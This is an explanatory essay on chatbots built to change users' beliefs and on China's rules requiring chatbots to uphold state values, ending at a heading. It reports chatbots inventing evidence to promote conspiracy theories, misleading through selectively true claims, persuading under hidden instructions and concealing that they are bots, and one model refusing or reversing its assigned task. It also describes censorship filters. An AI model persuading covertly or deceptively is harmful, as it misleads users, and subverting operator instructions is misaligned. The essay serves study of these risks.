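# Public-interest persuasion by chatbots and state-mandated ideology

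## Chatbots built to change beliefs, and the worry about governments

Some chatbots have instructions from their makers to persuade users of a particular belief, for example that a vaccine is safe or that a conspiracy theory is false. Researchers have tried such chatbots in health, education and politics, and health agencies are considering them for everyday use. Meanwhile, China requires chatbots on its market to conform to the values of its ruling party. Some people worry that a public used to chatbots that persuade for good ends will find it harder to object when a government decides which beliefs chatbots should promote.

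*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 trial of a chatbot designed to persuade parents to vaccinate their children against human papillomavirus (HPV), a common sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and throat cancer. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children had not had the vaccine, or who were unsure. They assigned half of the parents to talk for at least three minutes with GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. They instructed the model "to very effectively persuade parents to ensure their child receives the HPV vaccine". It was to open with the worry that the parent had rated highest in a survey about a week earlier, acknowledge it, correct any mistakes with facts, and keep the parent talking over several turns.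 Parents' intention to vaccinate rose immediately after the conversation, but no more than among parents who read official health pages, and the chatbots' effect was no longer detectable at 45 days.

The researchers had a *belief target* for these parents, meaning a belief that whoever builds or commissions a chatbot, rather than the user, chooses before the conversation and wants users to hold afterwards. The instructions named an action, getting the child vaccinated, but achieving it depended on parents' beliefs about the vaccine's safety and benefit. This was also a *public-interest belief target*, one that the people who set it justify by its benefit to the user or the public. The researchers justified theirs on the grounds that the vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers associated with HPV, while the vaccination rate among American adolescents has stayed at around 60%. The *provider*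 of a chatbot is the company or body that offers it to users. Here the provider was the research team, and OpenAI only supplied the model.

A mathematics tutor has a belief target too. In May and June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools took part in a trial on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. Some of them got help from LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching. Every wrong option in Eedi's multiple-choice questions corresponds to a known misconception, so the platform could give the model the question, the pupil's wrong answer, the right answer and an account of the likely mistake. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) prints the model's instructions, which were to address the misconception, ask one question at a time and not give the answer away. Pupils were meant to work out the answer themselves,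 but that answer was fixed in advance. Human tutors read each message before it was sent and changed about a quarter of them.

Debunking chatbots try to change the beliefs of adults who have not asked to be taught. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had American adults describe a conspiracy theory they found credible, then had a model argue with them, usually over three rounds. The model's goal was "to very effectively persuade users to stop believing in the conspiracy theory", nearly the wording of the HPV instructions. The prompt template has a blank for the user's theory, and the goal is always to reduce belief in it. The template has no instruction to check first whether the theory might be true, although the researchers note that some conspiracies are real.

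Tutoring chatbots and debunking chatbots are closely related. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) describes an educational experiment built on the software from an earlier conspiracy study by the same three researchers, with the instructions rewritten to address misconceptions.

An ordinary assistant is supposed to behave differently from all of these. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should act, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. The assistant should be "acting solely to support the user's explorations". (A revision in August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).) The assistant can still be definite about facts. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, it should give the answer that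 the evidence supports, and it may point out that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not go on to persuade. If the user writes that taxes are bad and adds "change my mind", it may argue for taxes, because the user has picked the goal and there is no belief target in the sense above.

Chatbots built to change beliefs differ from other chatbots more in their aims than in their effects, since both can change minds. In one version of their experiment, Costello and colleagues dropped the goal of persuading and told the model only to give accurate information about the evidence, and belief in the conspiracy theories still fell.

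### Where a target goes into a model

In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) distinguish three stages at which people can shape a model's answers. The stages differ a good deal in cost and in how deep the change goes.

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, its training data. Developers already filter this text to remove adult pages, personal details and junk, and they could use the same filters to remove a historical event or a school of thought. The model could not then reproduce the missing material unless somebody supplied it later. Changing the training data is the deepest and most expensive way to change a model, and only organisations that train models from scratch can do it. Censorship can also spread to a model through its training data without anyone intending it. Ball and Hackemann cite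 research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has so heavily shaped the available text.

*Post-training* is the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, in which developers train it to follow instructions and behave as its provider wants. In a common method, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers adjust the first model until it scores well. The result depends heavily on who the judges are and what instructions they receive. Other developers start from a written document. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how a user got one Claude model to reproduce a long text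 about its own values that was not in its instructions for the chat. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the text in training. Developers could train a model towards a belief target in the same way, and *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) names post-training for benign persuasion as one way models might come to persuade people without being prompted to.

The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and the user usually cannot see it. OpenAI separates its own instructions from those of outside developers who build products on its models, and acknowledges that users may be unaware of either. Writing a system prompt costs almost nothing, and it takes effect at once. The HPV researchers did no extra training and set the model's goal entirely in the prompt, so changing a few words would have redirected the same model to another vaccine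 or a different subject. System prompts give only shallow control, though, and can have unintended effects. When Elon Musk set out to correct answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot, the changes were apparently made in its system prompt. Ball and Hackemann report that Grok's tone soon shifted as he wished, but that some of the updates also led to antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler.

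### Four questions about a belief target

People often object to chatbots with an agenda for different reasons. Some object to who chose the belief being promoted, and others to how many chatbots must promote it, to users not knowing about it, or to the belief being false. These objections need separate answers because resolving one doesn't resolve the others.

Academics chose the target for the HPV chatbot, and a university ethics board had approved their plans. The people who write Eedi's questions chose it for the mathematics tutor, and an owner with strong political views chose it for Grok. The chooser may also be a ministry or a parliament. Who chooses matters partly because it affects what people can do about a bad choice. Customers can leave a company, and voters can remove a government if they have real elections, but neither remedy is much use to people who never learn that someone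 chose a target.

The HPV target applied only to two versions of one chatbot in one experiment, and outside the experiment a parent who disliked it could have asked a different chatbot. A *state mandate*, by contrast, is a legal duty on chatbot providers to promote, avoid or conform to certain views, backed by penalties or refusal of a licence. China's 2023 rules are the usual example, since they require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve. People debating these issues often overlook the case in between, a health ministry that runs its own vaccine chatbot. The state chooses that chatbot's target but doesn't bind any other provider to it.

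Users do not always know that they are talking to a chatbot, or what it has been instructed to do. Parents in the HPV trial read beforehand that its purpose was to see how people and AI can discuss complicated topics, and that the AI was "neutral and nonjudgmental". The screen did not mention the goal of persuading them. Most of Costello and colleagues' participants read much the same, but the researchers told one group that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief, and another that they would debate the AI, with each side trying to persuade the other. Eedi's prompt instructed the model to hide even the fact that it was a bot, although the pupils had consented to take part in a trial and a human tutor supervised every message. Commercial products raise the same issue. OpenAI's own document includes an example in which a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative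 action, and OpenAI concedes there that the person asking may not be aware of this.

People can also know more or less about an AI's attempt to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) used two kinds of warning. The general one told people that companies or others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate. The specific one added that this AI had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with a particular question, so only people who read it knew what the AI was targeting.

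Not all of the beliefs in these cases are simply true or false. The right answer to an algebra problem is plainly true. The evidence that the HPV vaccine is safe and beneficial is strong, and a clinician who checked 50 of the chatbot's more evidence-heavy replies found all of them accurate. Conspiracy theories are often false, but not always. Evidence alone can't decide whether the rich should pay more tax, and patriotism, which is on the Chinese list, is not true or false in the way that a claim about side effects is.

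A belief being true also doesn't determine how a chatbot persuades people of it. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that persuasion towards good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means. Costello and colleagues created something close to a test case when, in one version of their experiment, they told the model to talk people out of the same conspiracy theories without using evidence or reasoning. The goal was the same, but users would have been right to feel differently about the conversation.

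Suppose a parliament passed a law requiring every chatbot to tell users that the HPV vaccine is safe. The belief would be true, and users would know about the rule. Someone who objects only to falsehood or secrecy would accept this law, but someone who objects to the state dictating what all chatbots say would object to it for the same reason as in China. The dispute about precedent centers on cases like this one.

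### The precedent argument and two replies

According to the precedent argument, people who accept chatbots designed to change beliefs in the public interest are accepting that somebody may decide in advance what users should come to believe, so long as the belief is good for them. Governments also claim to know what is good for people, and unlike a university or a company, they can impose rules on every chatbot provider. Once a government moves on from vaccines to national history or the merits of the ruling party, its critics can object only to the choice of beliefs, because they have already accepted the practice. By this reasoning, accepting the vaccine chatbot makes state-mandated ideology in chatbots more likely, or at least harder to oppose.

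Ball and Hackemann raise a similar concern about the technology. They argue that the methods that stop a model from giving out bomb-making instructions can also stop it from giving out historical facts, and that a state could stretch the legal notion of harmful content to cover dissent. This danger doesn't depend on anyone having built a vaccine chatbot. The precedent argument differs because it is about what the public has conceded, so it would apply even if censors had to invent their methods from scratch.

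One reply is that a vaccine chatbot and a state mandate differ in kind. The chatbot makes claims that people can check, and it is one source among many. Under a mandate, the state prescribes a political outlook and punishes providers that depart from it. Some would call the chatbot health education and the mandate indoctrination, meaning teaching that makes people's beliefs resistant to evidence and argument. On this view, people can accept the chatbot without having to accept the mandate. Ball and Hackemann list a legal version of this reply among the objections to their own paper, which is that constitutions and independent courts in liberal democracies prevent governments from turning AI systems against basic rights. They add that this assumes a strong rule of law and a state willing and able to enforce it.

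The other reply is that no chatbot is free of chosen values. OpenAI acknowledges this in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes what counts as "helpful and safe" as "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making". Ball and Hackemann likewise doubt that any single model will ever be fully neutral, not least because people disagree about what neutrality would look like. If that is right, rejecting the vaccine chatbot would leave the choice of values to whoever wrote the chatbots' defaults.

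People can draw different conclusions from this second reply. Ball and Hackemann want many competing models, like a varied press. An official might instead reason that if somebody's values are going into a model anyway, they may as well be the government's. OpenAI admits to making value judgements but promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose.

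## How far chatbots move people towards true and false beliefs

The precedent argument relies on the assumption that a chatbot able to talk people into true beliefs can also talk them into false ones. If it could not, accepting a vaccine chatbot would concede little, because the same tool would be useless to a government that wanted to spread falsehoods. There is some reason to hope that chatbots lack this ability, since they persuade largely by giving evidence, and true claims usually have more evidence behind them.

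### The same theories, argued both ways

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested the assumption on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants sent four or five messages on average and then rated the theory again. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was usually arguing for something false.

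In the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for either side. Belief rose by 11.9 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.9 points among those who heard the case against it, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's safeguards did little to prevent this. GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to, and a version without the safeguards had much the same effects. When the chatbot promoted a theory, 22.8% of its claims were false, compared with 4.5% when it argued against one. People did not seem to notice. They rated the two chatbots as about equally biased and thought the one promoting the theory had better arguments.

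The truth did have some advantages. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In another experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that changed private beliefs a great deal. This may be because people are more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they believe.

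These results apply to people who had not made up their minds, so they do not show how well a chatbot would persuade a firm sceptic. The experiments also had no comparison group that talked about something else, although earlier studies found that beliefs in such groups hardly change.

To avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have lied to them. These participants then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the GPT-4o experiment, this cut belief by 15.4 points and left people slightly more sceptical than they had been at the start. So people can recover from a chatbot's falsehoods, at least when they get help within minutes. A state mandate would make that help harder to find, because it would apply to the second chatbot as well as the first.

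The fourth experiment used four of the leading models of the time, again with permission to invent evidence. When instructed to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in it by between 16 and 23 points. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points on average. Of the four models, only GPT-5.2 was therefore clearly more effective at promoting truth than falsehood. But this protection depends on whoever trains the model. A government with power over its country's providers could forbid it, or insist that the official account is the accurate one.

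### What a truth constraint can and cannot do

A *truth constraint* is an instruction that a persuading chatbot may use only accurate claims. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same persuasive task as before, but no longer allowed it to invent evidence and told it to make accurate and truthful arguments. Belief still fell by about 11 points when the chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory, but rose by only 4.6 points when it argued for one. False claims on the pro-conspiracy side dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations on that side, the model never really argued for the theory, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing the opposite. When it did argue for the theory, it had about two-thirds of its earlier effect. Changing a few sentences in the prompt made a large difference, though the researchers did not preregister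 this experiment and call its results exploratory.

A health agency could put a truth constraint into its contract with a provider, but the chatbot could still deceive people, because the constraint applies to each claim separately and claims that are all true can mislead. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, and fact-checking each claim would not detect it. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories without a truth constraint, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 11.5 points, about as much as the average. A chatbot could truthfully tell a parent that some girls fell ill in the weeks after an HPV vaccination, and leave out that unvaccinated girls fell ill just as often. It could also describe a government's record with correct growth figures and not mention the arrests.

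The constraint is also only as good as the model's knowledge, which is weakest on recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people in the first case and 1,042 in the second, all of whom already suspected a conspiracy. About half talked to a chatbot instructed to reduce their suspicion with evidence. The rest either read a list of 15 checked facts or debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. The debunking conversations lowered belief by about 7 points compared with the pet debate and about 6 points compared with the list of facts.

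These chatbots were persuasive even when they had little information. The public knew almost nothing about the man who shot at Trump, so the chatbot compensated by urging caution and pointing people to credible sources. In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the chatbot wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. The conversations about Kirk also raised trust in the official explanation by about 5 points compared with the debate about pets. The researchers hope that debunking would fail against a real conspiracy, but the chatbot's instructions set which side it would argue before anyone could know whether there was one. If a government ran a chatbot like this after a killing that involved its own police, requiring the chatbot to be truthful would offer little protection.

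Many political questions don't have a true answer, so a truth constraint could stop a chatbot from making up figures about them, but not from arguing for either side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, with a balance of left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

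In the same experiments, models persuaded people most when they filled their replies with checkable claims, but the prompts and training that made them do this also tended to make them less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was prompted to focus on information, compared with 78% with other prompts. The inaccuracy seems to have been a side effect rather than a cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

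Requiring chatbots to be truthful should weaken some kinds of propaganda much more than others. It worked well against conspiracy theories because few facts support them. A ruling party defending its economic record has plenty of facts to choose from, so its propaganda would probably lose much less of its effect.

### How strong the effects are, and how long they last

Most of these figures were measured within minutes of a conversation, but the HPV trial also followed up with parents after 45 days. Sehgal and colleagues give its results in standard deviations, which express an effect relative to how much people's answers vary. Right after the session, the official health pages had raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations, a chatbot with GPT-4o's usual long replies by 0.48, and a chatbot limited to three sentences per message by 0.33. After 45 days, only the official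 pages still had a detectable effect, a modest 0.17. None of the groups reported more vaccinations than parents who had received no message.

The trial recruited fewer parents than planned, more people dropped out of the chatbot groups, and 45 days is a short time to arrange an appointment. Chatbots did better in two other HPV trials that Sehgal and colleagues discuss. American parents who talked to a GPT-4 chatbot became keener on vaccination than parents who read a government brochure, but they also spent much longer on it, and the researchers measured the effect in the same sitting. In China, parents who could consult a vaccine chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccination than parents who got nothing. A chatbot that parents can return to with questions may do more good than a three-minute conversation. Still, an official leaflet sets a high standard,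 and agencies do not yet have strong evidence that vaccine chatbots are necessary.

Chatbots look more persuasive when compared with human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several groups of people in text conversations, mostly about British policy. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time for research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, compared with 21.3 pence for Claude Opus 4.6.

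The models won mainly by saying more. They averaged 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The total number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. If people can't screen out falsehoods, accuracy depends on whoever builds or runs the chatbot.

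Even these effects mostly wore off. After five to ten months, the models' effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. In the earlier experiments on 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The crisis experiments had mixed results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked to the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A similar follow-up after Kirk's death found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting.

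One conversation is therefore unlikely to give anyone a lasting ideology. But a government that could influence an assistant people use every day could try to persuade them over many conversations.

### Hidden argument in an everyday assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this. They built an assistant with web search and other common features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. The others had an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their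 view.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved it by 1 point, which could be chance, although a broader three-question measure showed a small effect.

The assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations in the hidden-argument group, and 40% of people in that group never encountered it, even after the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to create openings. Rarity does not fully explain the weak effect. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those who gave it the fewest, but they did not change their minds any more. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be weakly persuasive. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a conversation with the hidden argument,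 compared with 212 when the argument was open.

Despite the assistant's restraint, users rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary version. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study, though they used it about as much during the study.

A government that put one political message into the hidden instructions of popular chatbots would therefore probably gain little and make some users suspicious. Velez and colleagues add that even a small effect could matter in a close election. They expect smaller effects on more divisive subjects than on basic income, about which few Americans have firm views.

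A state mandate would differ from the experiment in several ways that favour the state. It could cover many subjects and last for years, and users could not escape it by switching to a competitor. Providers could build the official line into post-training, which the experiment did not try and which can make models more persuasive. A mandate can also make chatbots withhold information instead of arguing, for example by refusing to discuss a massacre. None of these experiments measured what happens to people's beliefs when information is missing. However, a political line that runs through many topics gives outside testers more chances to detect it.

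An official line would probably have most effect when users bring up politics themselves, because these exchanges are closer to the open conversation. They are uncommon: Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in September 2026, when about 6% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.5% were about elections or voting. Across hundreds of millions of users, this would still be many conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that companies that build the most persuasive models could gain power by deciding which positions those models promote. Under a state mandate, the government would make that decision.

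### Methods that serve any purpose

Most of the persuasion experiments changed little more than a model's instructions. Ball and Hackemann argue that censors can also use every method developers use for alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend), and they rate what it takes to misuse each stage of a model's development. The weights in the table are the numbers that store what a model has learned.

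| | Filtering training data | Post-training | Controls at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights | The running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

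A list of forbidden words or websites is enough to remove a particular event from the training data. Removing a point of view is harder and requires a classifier, a second model that sorts text into categories. However, advances in language models are making good classifiers easier to build.

Developers can use the same method to protect a model from a government's influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filter Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They single out Russian-language text on certain topics, such as LGBT rights, because Russian law punishes dissent on them and much of what remains online repeats the state's view. A Russian censor could use a similar filter to remove dissent instead.

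Post-training costs less and does not always require a leading company's resources. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues took a small Llama model, whose weights anyone can download, and paired it with a second model trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the second model picked the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ball and Hackemann point out that providers that train their models on written principles can change their models' behaviour with even less effort, because rewriting a document is less work than collecting thousands of new human judgements. Later training can undo such changes, though, and determined users can often get around them.

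Controls at run time include the system prompt and separate filters that check what the user writes or what the model answers. Providers can add or remove these controls without retraining the model. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* reporters who watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

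A government seldom has to do this work itself. It can pass a law that leaves the costs to providers, as China does by requiring companies to test their models' answers to political questions. It can also block foreign models, and Ball and Hackemann accept that this kind of censorship needs no alignment methods. The HPV chatbot needed only the cheapest of these methods, so refusing to build it would not have deprived a censor of anything.

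Ball and Hackemann define misuse by what people do with the methods, since good and bad actors use the same ones. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, including freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. A vaccine chatbot that doesn't interfere with other sources of information fits neither description, while a legal ban on discussing a massacre clearly fits the first.

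## What China requires chatbots to say and refuse

China regulates chatbots mainly through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Seven government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the measures in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public does not have to follow them.

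### The five clauses of Article 4

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) binds both providers and users of generative AI services, and begins with the duty to uphold core socialist values. The article has five clauses in the English text from AGORA, a database of AI laws.

Clause 1 states the duty and bans content that Chinese law prohibits. Examples include incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, threats to national security, harm to the nation's image, separatism, and undermining national unity or social stability. The list also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information".

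Clause 2 requires providers to prevent discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health at every stage from choosing training data to running the service. Clause 3 protects intellectual property and trade secrets and forbids unfair competition. Clause 4 forbids endangering other people's physical or psychological well-being and protects their privacy and reputation. Clause 5 requires providers to take effective measures to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate.

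Most of clauses 2 to 5 would look ordinary in a democracy's law. A chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose to a patient would probably breach Article 4, as would one that called for an end to Communist Party rule, and the same regulators handle both kinds of breach.

The Measures do not list the twelve values. The Party groups them by whom they concern:

- for the country: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony
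- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law
- for citizens: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship

Few governments would reject any of these words, which give a programmer little guidance on what a chatbot may answer. A user could cite "democracy" to argue for multi-party elections, but the provider would care more about the ban on subversion. In practice, the prohibitions determine most of what clause 1 requires.

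The April 2023 draft was stricter in some respects. It said AI output should "embody" core socialist values, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China seeks to regulate AI technology, demands content reflect core socialist values* (2023). The translation in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) renders the same Chinese verb as "reflect". Read literally, this requirement applied to every answer, even a recipe. The final text instead requires the provision and use of the service to "uphold" the values, or to "adhere to" them in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

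The regulators softened the duty of truthfulness in a similar way. The draft required output to be true and accurate, which no provider of a language model could have guaranteed. They also exempted research, and removed a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content. But they added harm to the nation's image to the list of prohibited content.

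Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for a free-speech research centre, argue in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (2025) that the softer wording leaves officials plenty of power, because Chinese officials and courts interpret terms such as "social order" and "social morality" broadly. They call the result "censorship by design". China came last in their comparison of how six jurisdictions protect free expression in AI.

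### Where the wording came from

Most of clause 1 is older than ChatGPT. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already committed the state to spreading core socialist values online. It also banned content that incited subversion, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, in much the same order as the Measures. In 2020, rules on online content listed 11 types of "illegal" and 9 types of "unhealthy" information that websites should keep out.

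Regulators then extended these ideas from what people post to what software selects or generates. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, dates the rules on recommendation algorithms to March 2022 and those on "deep synthesis", such as face-swapped video, to January 2023. The recommendation rules required companies to uphold mainstream values and spread "positive energy", which is closer than most of the bans to a duty to promote something.

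Under the Measures, chatbot providers file their algorithms through the system created for recommendation feeds and label generated images and video under the deep-synthesis rules. The technical standard for chatbots takes its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from the 2020 content rules. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* compared a draft of that standard with the content rules and found that the prohibitions generally matched, with more detail in places and some omissions.

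China, at least, did not need a precedent from chatbots that persuade people for their own good. Neither the draft nor the final Measures mention such chatbots, and the core wording predates them. Regulators extended an existing system for controlling websites to chatbot providers. Under the Measures, a provider is legally responsible for its chatbot's answers as a producer of online content, even though nobody at the company has written or read them.

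### From security assessment to pass mark

A provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase covers services that could influence what the public thinks or help people organise, which includes almost any general-purpose chatbot.

The Measures do not explain how to assess a chatbot. A national committee on cybersecurity standards did so in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Under the document, the provider runs the tests itself or hires an outside firm, records a result for every provision, and submits the report when it files. If the provider runs the tests itself, its legal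 representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for its legality must all sign the report. A provider that builds on another company's model must choose one that has already been filed.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced this document on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and some of the companies that take the tests, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The T means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, although according to its text it supports the filing process. The introduction to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation of the standard, expresses doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so fast.

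Both documents turn Article 4 into 31 "safety risks". Nine concern discrimination, five business violations, seven other people's rights, and two the accuracy and usefulness of services such as medical information. The remaining eight are listed as content that violates core socialist values. They mostly repeat the prohibitions in clause 1, and none mentions friendship, integrity or any other value by name. Under the tests, a chatbot therefore upholds the values by not producing certain content.

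Suppose a company prepares the smallest sets of questions that the 2025 standard allows and tests its chatbot on the smallest samples. It would need these results:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Does the chatbot refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
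| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |

The 90% mark is less strict about politics than it looks. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each of the eight core-values risks, or 400 of the 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would then contain about 200 of them. A chatbot that handled everything else perfectly could give a forbidden answer to half of these 200 and still pass. (The standard also requires a second check of at least 1,000 answers by keywords or automatic classifiers, with the same pass mark.)

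Such a chatbot would fail the refusal test. At least 160 of the test's 500 questions must concern the core-values risks, so a sample of 300 would include about 96. Even if all 15 permitted failures were among these, the chatbot would have to refuse at least 81 of them to pass.

The third test prevents a company from refusing every question about China. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company therefore has to answer questions on subjects where a wrong answer could count as harming the nation's image. The easiest way to meet both requirements is to agree with the official account.

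Press reports have described companies preparing tens of thousands of test questions. The standard requires far fewer, but its numbers are minimums. The questions must cover every language and medium the service supports, and companies must update them at least monthly. Officials may also expect more in practice than the standard requires.

The standard also applies to training data. A provider must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy. The provider then filters the data it collects. At least 96% of items must be acceptable when a person checks at least 4,000 of them, and at least 98% when software checks a tenth of the data. Providers also need a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama regard this kind of filtering as excluding whatever the Party considers politically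 sensitive. The Measures call for "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data, but an accurate source that is critical of the Party could still fail the 5% test.

The accuracy requirement has a similar weakness. Providers must bring their output closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Both would usually lead to the right answer to a question about vaccines, but earlier censorship has partly shaped the mainstream perception of disputed events in Chinese history.

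Supervision continues after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the provider's training data and algorithms, and users can file complaints. Under TC260-003, providers were also to consider suspending users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers set their own limits, which they must announce. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. They can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules.

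Article 4 is a state mandate because a company that objects to the official line cannot offer the Chinese public a chatbot that departs from it without risking these penalties.

### Rules for human-like chatbots

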